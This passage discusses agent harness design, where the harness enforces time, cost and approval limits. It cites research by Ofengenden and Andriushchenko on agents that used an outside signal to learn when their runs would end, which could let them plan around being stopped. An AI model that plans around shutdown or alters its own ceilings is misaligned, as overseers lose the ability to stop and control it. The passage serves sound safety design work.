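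A sensible division is for the harness, the software around the model, to enforce firm limits on time and money and require approval for actions that people can't undo, while the model works out what the user wants and asks when that is unclear. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* also treats the harness as a place to enforce limits on cost and security. Approval requests have to be rare enough that people read them.

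Agents must also be unable to change their ceilings. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation of agents that used an outside signal to find out when their runs would end. Those agents are believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs. An agent that keeps time well can stay within a budget more easily, but it can also plan around when someone will stop it. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's own experiments, the agents could look at a clock but could not change the timer that measured them.
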